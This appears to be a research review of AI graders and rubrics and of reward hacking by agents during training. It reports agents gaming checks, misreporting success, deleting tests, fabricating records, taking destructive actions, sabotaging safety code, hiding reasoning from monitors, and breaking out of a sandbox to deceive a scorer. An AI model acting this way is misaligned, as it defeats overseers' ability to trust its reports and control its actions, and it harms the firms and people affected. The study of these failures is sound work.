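Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of the improvement in their verifier's agreement with people. Their early rubrics had three common faults.

The first was inventing requirements. One user wanted a concert in Nashville and some songs by the performers. The old rubric also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had mentioned. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the invented criteria, the same attempt scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

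Another fault was penalising one error several times. An agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake, but Kirkpatrick is longer. A rubric that also marks the net worth as wrong penalises the agent twice for the same mistake. The improved verifier deducts points for the name, then checks whether the agent correctly looked up the net worth of the person it chose. The outcome still counts as a failure because the user gets the wrong answer.

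The third fault appeared when the model wrote the rubric and scored the attempt in a single request. It tended to write criteria the agent had already met, so the Universal Verifier now writes its rubric first.

Rubrics can also reward the same success several times. Shi and colleagues at Scale AI describe a task in which the agent had to turn messy data into a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck. The rubric checked the same figures in all three, so one correct calculation earned credit three times. The researchers merged the repeated criteria.

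### How often the judge is wrong

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges on 140 attempts labelled by Microsoft's human annotators and another 106 labelled by annotators working for the company Browserbase. WebVoyager's judge looks at the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge selects the screenshots that seem relevant and reads the log of actions. In the table, the false-pass rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge passed, and the false-fail rate is the share of successful attempts that it failed.

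| Judge and underlying model | False passes (140 attempts) | False fails (140 attempts) | False passes (106 attempts) | False fails (106 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

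Giving the older judges a stronger model made them stricter, so they passed less bad work but failed more good work. The Universal Verifier used the same model and wrongly passed far fewer attempts, which suggests its design is responsible. It still failed nearly a third of the successful attempts.

As with the flawed invoice grader, false passes can outnumber real successes when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts. At the rates measured on the 140 attempts, WebVoyager's original judge would reward 76 good attempts and 405 bad ones, so only 16 percent of the rewarded attempts would be good. The Universal Verifier would reward 68 good attempts and 9 bad ones, or 88 percent good. With its 8 percent false-pass rate from the other set, it would reward 69 good attempts and 72 bad ones, so more than half would be bad.

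The higher rate may be the better guide, because the verifier's designer repeatedly tested new versions on the 140 attempts and the final version may fit them unusually well.

The figures for the 106 attempts also make the verifier look better than it should, for a different reason. The Browserbase annotators first judged each attempt without seeing the verifier's verdict, then read its reasoning and judged again, and the table uses their second judgements. Against their first judgements, the verifier's false-fail rate was 62 percent, and its kappa with the annotators was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators. After they read its reasoning, its kappa with them rose to 0.58, while the kappa between annotators was 0.53. So the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with one another holds only for people who have seen its reasoning.

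Of the 34 outcome judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure. Some of these were clearly corrections. For example, one annotator had passed an agent's choice of the cheapest certified used Porsche 911, then noticed a cheaper one in the search results. Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. The actual false-fail rate on this set is therefore probably between 31 and 62 percent.

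### Identical files, different scores

An AI judge can also give identical work different scores. Shi and colleagues gave Scale AI's production judge three identical copies of a file, and it returned scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. If those were the three attempts in a GRPO group, their advantages would be −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02, and training would favour some copies over others even though they are identical.

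The company also gave an AI judge a financial memo known to be perfect, which scored only 0.5. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The judge nevertheless marked the chart criteria as correct, while noting that it couldn't verify the data. Once a vision model described the charts, the perfect memo scored 0.98. The new judge also caught a leading model drawing a loss as a gain, and cut its score to 0.35.

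AI judges often mark work correct without enough evidence. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 attempts at computer tasks, each labelled by three people. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7 percent of the time. On 284 especially difficult attempts, it was right 69.7 percent of the time, and the average judge was right 52 percent of the time. About 70 percent of those attempts were failures, so a judge that marked every one as a failure would have done about as well as the best model.

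In about two-thirds of the errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task. They relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the text of its reasoning and actions changed 22.7 percent of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5 to 7 percent. This is a serious weakness for training because agents often report success after failing, as they did in ThinkingBox.

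Adding more judges helps only a little. Sun and colleagues found that asking the same judge again changed 6 to 9 percent of its verdicts, but a majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. The judges tended to make the same mistakes.

Cost also limits the choice of judge. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100 to judge the whole set once, or roughly 10 cents per attempt. At that price, judging the 25,000 attempts in one of Xiaomi's training steps would cost about $2,500. The Universal Verifier made 65 calls to language models for a typical attempt with 47 screenshots. Sun and colleagues trained a smaller judge that was 85.6 percent accurate and cost far less to run.

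### Agents trained on a judge's verdict

An imperfect judge can still provide a useful reward. *OpenWebRL* (2026) reports that training a small web agent on GPT-4.1's verdicts raised its average success rate on three benchmarks from 52.0 to 68.4 percent. The 43,200 verdicts in a typical run cost about 545 dollars. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that had learned to imitate GPT-4.1 gave 68.3 percent. With a similar-sized judge that lacked this training, the agent earned higher rewards but succeeded substantially less often in tests.

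The three benchmarks in this experiment also rely on AI judges, so the absolute success rates may be too high. On WebVoyager, the benchmark's own judge passed 74.6 percent of attempts by the agent Fara-7B, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9 percent.

Wan and colleagues could measure the gap between judged and actual success more directly. They trained agents on tasks in the Chrome browser, presentation software and the operating system, using either an AI judge or OSWorld's coded checks as the reward. They ran the coded checks on every attempt in both cases. The table shows how much the pass rates rose over 75 training steps for one of the two models.

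| Judge used as the reward | Rise in pass rate according to the judge | Rise according to coded checks |
|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points |

Someone watching only CUAJudge's verdicts would have thought that training was going very well. The coded checks confirmed about a sixth of the improvement.

But the experiment also gives the best evidence for AI judges. On new tasks, agents trained with SeekJudge succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often than agents trained on the coded checks, even though those same checks were the measure of success. The difference is nearly three times its standard error. However, each kind of software had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, so the result may not hold for office work in general.

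One possible reason is that coded checks make mistakes too. In a separate set of about 1,000 attempts, an AI judge and the coded checks disagreed on 71. A person who didn't know which verdict came from which agreed with the judge on 48 of them. SeekJudge's partial credit may also have helped. In one test, adding scores for individual steps raised success on new tasks from 33.6 to 38.8 percent.

### Training on rubrics for written answers

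The most detailed studies of training on rubrics use long answers to medical and scientific questions. These answers are more like a financial memo than a change to a database.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on such questions twice, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. Three leading models that were not used in the training then checked the judges' decisions. The researchers counted the criteria that a judge had just begun to credit but all three models rejected.

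With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones. With the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not grow.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. In 36 percent of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. In the cleaning-firm email, for example, a judge might accept "we noticed a problem with your invoice" as an explanation of the missed week.

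A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. After a model was trained with the strong judge on medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8 percent of the questions. When the same judges compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual accuracy and 2.91 for conciseness.

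The rubrics may explain this result. About 90 percent of their weight went to including something, and less than 9 percent to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more wrong ones. The email rubric has the same weakness, because none of its five points would discourage a three-page apology. The study had no human readers compare the final answers, and the researchers ran each experiment only once, but all three judges' scores showed the same pattern.

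Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the split during training. They trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same test answers every 20 steps. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2 percent and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 percent. On scientific questions, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

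A constant difference in strictness between Sonnet and the other judge would not explain why one score fell while the other rose. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide more direct evidence that a judge's bias can cause the damage. They added a bonus to a judge's score for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. On a medical benchmark, a model that scored 42.8 before training reached 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, but fell to 36.1 when the judge also rewarded self-praise. In six of eight experiments, the model began exploiting the added bias between steps 68 and 478. In the other two it never did, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

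Judges can have a similar weakness even when no one has planted it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that answers could earn high scores by claiming to be correct. When a judge regraded a set of answers under instructions to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The new instructions were generally stricter, so empty claims may not account for the whole drop.

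### Making rubrics harder to exploit

Yang and colleagues tried leaving out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step. They scored all the answers to a question with the same reduced rubric, so GRPO could still compare them fairly. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time, while a good answer does well on whichever criteria remain.

For the largest model, leaving out half of the criteria raised Sonnet's average score late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 points on scientific ones. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the score on scientific questions still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between answers worked less well than leaving the rubric unchanged.

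Developers can also stop training before quality declines. Yang and colleagues used Sonnet only for occasional tests because it costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write the same answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as training improves the model. With the weak judge, they stopped converging at about the time real quality peaked, while the judge's score kept rising.

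Other repairs change the rubric before training begins. *RubricArmor* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with a rubric written by people and replacing every item that code can verify with a coded check. The AI judge scores only the remaining items, after an expert has confirmed that the judge can see all the material it needs. For the email to the cleaning firm, code would check the address and the invoice number, and the judge would decide only whether the explanation was accurate, courteous and clear. The developer could also subtract points for unnecessary length or for promising a payment that the manager had not approved.

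## Shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task

A shortcut, which researchers usually call reward hacking, is behaviour that earns high reward without doing the intended task. For example, an answer can earn points from an AI judge by praising itself, and an agent can pass a careless check by leaving the right amount in an invoice's comments.

A shortcut is a way of working that repeatedly produces false passes, each of which is a single wrong verdict, so training can turn it into a habit. Two questions about an attempt distinguish shortcuts from things that resemble them.

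| What the agent does with the 12,400-dollar invoice | Does it earn reward? | Is the job done? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the amount and enters 14,200 | No | No | An honest mistake |
| Enters the right due date, but the check wants another format | No | Yes | A grader's error |
| Finds the supplier through an old purchase order and enters everything correctly | Yes | Yes | A legitimate solution, even if nobody expected it |
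| Puts the right amount in the comments and a wrong one in the amount field | Yes | No | A shortcut |

A mistake can become a shortcut. If the agent misreads an amount and the grader overlooks it, both have simply made an error. But if the reward also favours fast work, careless reading starts to earn more reward than careful reading, and training will encourage it.

The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything. The agent that circled in CoastRunners had no concept of a race. Today's models often know when a shortcut is unwanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code although they showed awareness that users wouldn't want this, and that disavowed cheating when asked about it. Honest mistakes are therefore unlikely in those cases, but training would update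 the weights in the same way whether the exploit was deliberate or a mistake.

### The basic economy ticket

*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a harder case, in which the model played an airline's service agent in a newer version of tau-bench. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wanted different flights, but the airline's policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets. The benchmark's developers expected a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy allowed cabin changes, so it upgraded the ticket to a class that permits flight changes and then changed the flights. The grader marked the attempt as a failure.

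The model lost the point for this solution, so it can't be a shortcut to reward. It is less clear whether the agent did the job. If the airline forbids changes so that it can charge more for flexibility, a customer who pays for the upgrade has bought that flexibility, and the grader was wrong. But if the agent had then moved the customer back to basic economy and refunded the difference, each step might still have fit the written policy, and the airline would have given away the flexibility for free. Anthropic considered the actual solution legitimate, but acknowledged that in other contexts a clever route around an intended limit could count as reward hacking.

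The customer wanted new flights, the airline wanted its fare rules to hold, and the benchmark's developers wanted a refusal. The agent should be scored by what the airline wanted, because it is doing the airline's work. Scoring it by what the customer wanted would reward it for giving away free flights. The developers' expectation matters only as a guess at what the airline wants, and here the guess was probably too narrow. But only their expectation affects training, so an agent trained on this grader would learn to refuse customers whom the airline might have been glad to help.

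The wording of a task can also leave its intention unclear. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which OpenAI's Astra model had to play chess against a strong program. The instructions described it as a test of "your ability", and a chess engine was available on the computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 games and never mentioned it in its final report. When Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", Astra used the engine in only one of ten games and lost the other nine.

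Hoang argues that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one. Brendan Long, a commenter, replied that users can't try every phrasing and have to know beforehand that the model will do what they mean. Astra didn't mention the engine, which makes it less likely that it simply failed to infer the rule, but the second result suggests that it follows clearly stated limits. Employers should therefore state their limits, although a developer writing a reward still has to assume that an agent will cross an unstated limit if doing so raises its score.

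### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares the true reward, which measures what people actually want, with the proxy, the reward that the developer wrote. Let *J*₁(π) be the average true reward of a policy π, and *J*₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

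*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

The agent could change its behaviour in a way that raises the score but makes things worse. A proxy avoids this problem even if it scores a good policy and a bad one equally, as long as it never ranks the bad one higher.

This example compares three policies for the invoice, using invented values for the firm. A correct entry is worth 1, leaving the invoice alone is worth 0, and entering it under the wrong supplier is worth −4 because the money may go to the wrong company.

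| Policy | Value to the firm | Share of the eight requirements met | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the invoice correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the invoice alone | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Enters it under the wrong supplier | −4 | 7/8 | 0 |

The share of requirements met is hackable because it ranks choosing the wrong supplier above leaving the invoice alone, even though that is the worse outcome. The all-or-nothing reward is not hackable on these three policies. It gives both failures the same score, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

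That protection disappears once the agent can mix its behaviour. Suppose one agent enters the invoice correctly half the time and under the wrong supplier the other half. Its average reward is 0.5, but its average value to the firm is (1 − 4) ÷ 2, or −1.5. A more cautious agent enters the invoice correctly 40 percent of the time and otherwise leaves it alone. Its average reward and its average value to the firm are both 0.4, so the all-or-nothing reward ranks the reckless agent higher.

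In their main theorem, Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent may choose any probabilities for its actions, and neither reward is constant, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward has one direction in which it rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other.

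For the invoice, the safe scores are 1, 0 and −4, or the same numbers shifted and rescaled, such as 5, 4 and 0. To choose them, the developer would have to know that one wrong supplier costs four times as much as one correct entry is worth, and few firms could supply that figure. The theorem still applies if the developer considers only policies that already score well. If the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't a perfect copy of the true reward. But a language model's policy is probabilistic, so its situation is closer to the one the theorem covers.

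The theorem shows that a harmful improvement exists, but the agent may not find it in training. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, since it also counts excellent behaviour that the proxy undervalues. They note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. In practice, they recommend limiting the policies available to the agent or limiting how hard training optimises the reward. An accounts department could limit the policies by giving the agent no command for changing bank details.

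*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that starts from a reference policy, such as the model before training. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under that policy. It is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it, which is what training aims for, earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions.

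On an ordinary invoice, the all-or-nothing reward passes this test, because the agent maximizes it by entering every invoice correctly. But suppose the firm has two suppliers called Brightway and the PDF has no tax number. The agent can only guess or leave the invoice for a person. A guess is right half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average and is worth −1.5 to the firm. If the untrained model guesses on one such invoice in ten, its average value to the firm is −0.15. Guessing every time maximizes the reward but lowers that value to −1.5. The developer could fix this by rewarding the agent for asking about an invoice it cannot resolve.

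### The gaps that agents have used

Many observed shortcuts exploit checks that look for a sign of the work instead of the work itself. Shi and colleagues at Scale AI describe graders that search a document for expected words or numbers. An agent can get full marks from them with loose text that has no table and doesn't show which number belongs to which label. Other graders measure how much wording the result shares with the expected text, so an agent can score well by copying the request into its report. The same weakness lets blank templates earn over 80 percent, and it let the Jira agent earn points by repeating a tool call. The fix is to recompute the result from what the agent submitted.

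Agents can sometimes earn reward by copying the answer. In a Scale AI task that required two financial risk reports, one agent skipped the analysis, opened the file of expected answers and copied them word for word. The reports passed. A better test of the reports would not have caught this, because their content was correct, and only the record of the agent's actions revealed the copying. A real firm has no answer file, so an agent with this habit would have little practice at the risk analysis it would need to do there.

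The same gap is common in programming. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a Cursor audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. An AI auditor judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out in 63 percent of the successful attempts.

Shi and colleagues distinguish between whether an agent could game the rubric and whether it did. In another of their tasks, most of the reward came from matching a set of expected files, so an agent could have scored well by reproducing the expected values without cleaning any data. That was a fault in the rubric, regardless of what any agent did. The agent that copied the risk reports did cheat, and the evidence was in its actions. Shi and colleagues advise developers to repair weak rubrics and flag cheating agents, but never to treat a weak rubric as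 proof that an agent cheated.

Agents have also changed the tests used to evaluate them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to convert a set of software tests. It deleted one it could not get to work, then said it had converted the tests. An invoice agent with access to the policy document could similarly raise the 10,000-dollar limit for approval. The remedy here is to deny the agent permission to change the rules or the tests.

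The last gap is harm that the grader does not check for. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports an example from the reward hacking benchmark in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of files that programming tools reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A grader that checked only free disk space would have passed this attempt.

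Performance targets also encourage shortcuts in business settings, as with the unpaid refunds in Vending-Bench. AI Productivity's *Benchmark Shows AI Agents Will Game Their Own Metrics When Under Pressure* describes a simulated trucking company whose agent had to keep on-time deliveries above 98 percent and began fabricating drivers' rest records. An employer setting requirements for a delivery schedule would be unlikely to think of prohibiting this, and a check on arrival times would not detect it.

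### How often agents cheat now

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 and has tested 20 models. The reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan counts a run as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

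| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and the bottom are far too large to be chance, but those among the leaders may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If each of 25 scenarios were run five times, one cheating run out of the 125 would be 0.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

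A firm cannot use the average to predict how often an agent would cheat in its accounts department. The average weights every scenario equally, whereas the firm's agent might encounter some opportunities to cheat every day and others never. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, so a firm cannot compare them with its own work. The figures also describe only finished models, so they don't show what a model would learn if a developer trained it further on a grader with a loophole.

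Other measurements vary just as much with the setting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models cybersecurity tasks with fixed limits and counted any action that went outside the scope or broke the rules to reach the goal. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. In the business-style test with the trucking company, misconduct ranged from 1.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

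Zhang's study covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, so it is closer to ordinary use. About 2 percent of the sessions contained a severe case of misrepresented success, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of avoiding oversight, such as claiming an approval that a reviewing agent never gave. No comparable count exists for clerical work. Programmers can at least run tests to check an agent's claims.

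Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 43.4 percent of them as overeagerness and only 6.0 percent as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and the reward hacking figure is probably too low because users can't report a shortcut they haven't noticed.

### What an agent learns besides the shortcut

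A developer might accept a few bad habits on training tasks if they stayed there. Several experiments suggest that they spread.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, in some versions of the experiment by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to do things that no reward had encouraged, such as deceiving people and cooperating with malicious characters. When the team had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12 percent of attempts.

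Rogero notes that later training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. For an employer, this is worse than the reverse, because the agent would seem trustworthy in conversation and misbehave at work. Preventing the cheating worked, as did safety training on a wider variety of situations.

One counterintuitive remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model still cheated in nearly every attempt. It probably worked because GRPO and similar methods reinforce everything in a rewarded attempt, including the reasoning. Rewarding a model that decided to deceive its developers would therefore make it more inclined to deceive, whereas a model with permission to cheat has only followed instructions. Rogero cautions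 that nobody fully understands why the method works and that later research has found gaps in it. The method also would not fix the accounts, because an inoculated agent may still put the amount in the comments.

The experiment taught the model how to cheat in advance and used tasks on which cheating was possible. Its results are therefore good evidence of what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but weak evidence of how often that happens in ordinary training. Anthropic returned to the subject in August 2026, and Faisal reports that models in that research also went on to more serious misbehaviour after learning to cheat in training.

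An independent study, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, found a similar spread with a simpler method, training a model on examples of cheating that did little harm, without reinforcement learning. The rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of cheating that required the model to evade oversight from 23 to 50 percent. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so they differed less from one another than, say, handling invoices differs from answering customer complaints.

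The effect also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Cheating spread from one problem to another much more readily in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. The researchers had trouble getting the Qwen 3 models to cheat at all through reinforcement learning.

Agents can learn to cheat without any change to their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. On a new problem, with no teammates' work in view, the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted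 and 32 percent among the others. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34 percent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it.

Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, got a very different result. Mawer planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat or removed it. Mawer concludes that the danger lies in the rules for accepting work. That fits Vaid's set-up, in which the agents had information that passing the visible tests was enough. If several agents in an office can read one another's finished invoices, the old invoices are less of a concern than an announcement that anything the software accepts will count.

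In July 2026, a real incident went further than any of these experiments when OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity benchmark in a supposedly isolated environment. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and agents broke out and attacked the AI repository Hugging Face. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had by then been exploiting an internal system for over two months of training, and the company patched the system and continued training them. Attempts that succeeded through the exploit had earned reward like any others.

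### Whether better models make poor rewards tolerable

Some of this evidence supports the optimistic view that a gap in the grader does little harm if a model understands what people want and cares about it. Anthropic's score on Gray Swan's test improved from 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, also tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that increasingly strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system.

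The evidence on whether more capable models cheat less is mixed. The US standards agency NIST cites research in which more capable models generally cheated more on tests that were impossible to pass honestly. Rogero lists studies that point in both directions, and notes that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model tested with the same set-up. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports AISI's view that cheating depends largely on how a developer trains a model, including its alignment training, and not just on capability. The low cheating scores of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are therefore probably the result of their developers' efforts, which a poor reward could undo.

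Like other false passes, cheats can outnumber honest successes when success is rare. The table shows what share of rewarded attempts would be cheats if a grader had a gap and every attempt to exploit it succeeded. The three rates it uses come from Gray Swan's test and are only examples.

| How often the agent cheats | Honest success 50% | Honest success 2% | Honest success 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
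| 0.8% | 2% | 29% | 89% |
| 4.1% | 8% | 67% | 98% |
| 14.1% | 22% | 88% | 99% |

A model as well-behaved as GPT-6.2 Astra would hardly be affected on a routine invoice, but on a task that it almost never completes honestly, nearly all of the reinforcement would go to cheating. In a group of 16 attempts, there would be about a 12 percent chance that at least one cheated. If a cheating attempt were the only one to pass, it would receive all of the group's positive advantage. The table may be too favourable, because models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder variants, according to Rogero.

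Choosing tasks by their pass rate doesn't prevent these shortcuts, because passes earned by cheating count toward the rate. A task that the agent can pass only by cheating could still meet the minimum pass rate of 2 or 3 percent that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted.

Monitoring for cheating catches some of these cases. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that an AI judge was highly effective at recognising unambiguous reward hacking in programming, while additional hidden tests helped very little. But including such a judge in the reward is risky. Rogero warns that when developers penalise a model for what a monitor reads in its reasoning, the model can learn to hide the reasoning and keep cheating.

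When an agent rarely passes a task, a person can check its successes for shortcuts. If it passes three times in a hundred attempts, someone can read those three transcripts before the task goes into training.
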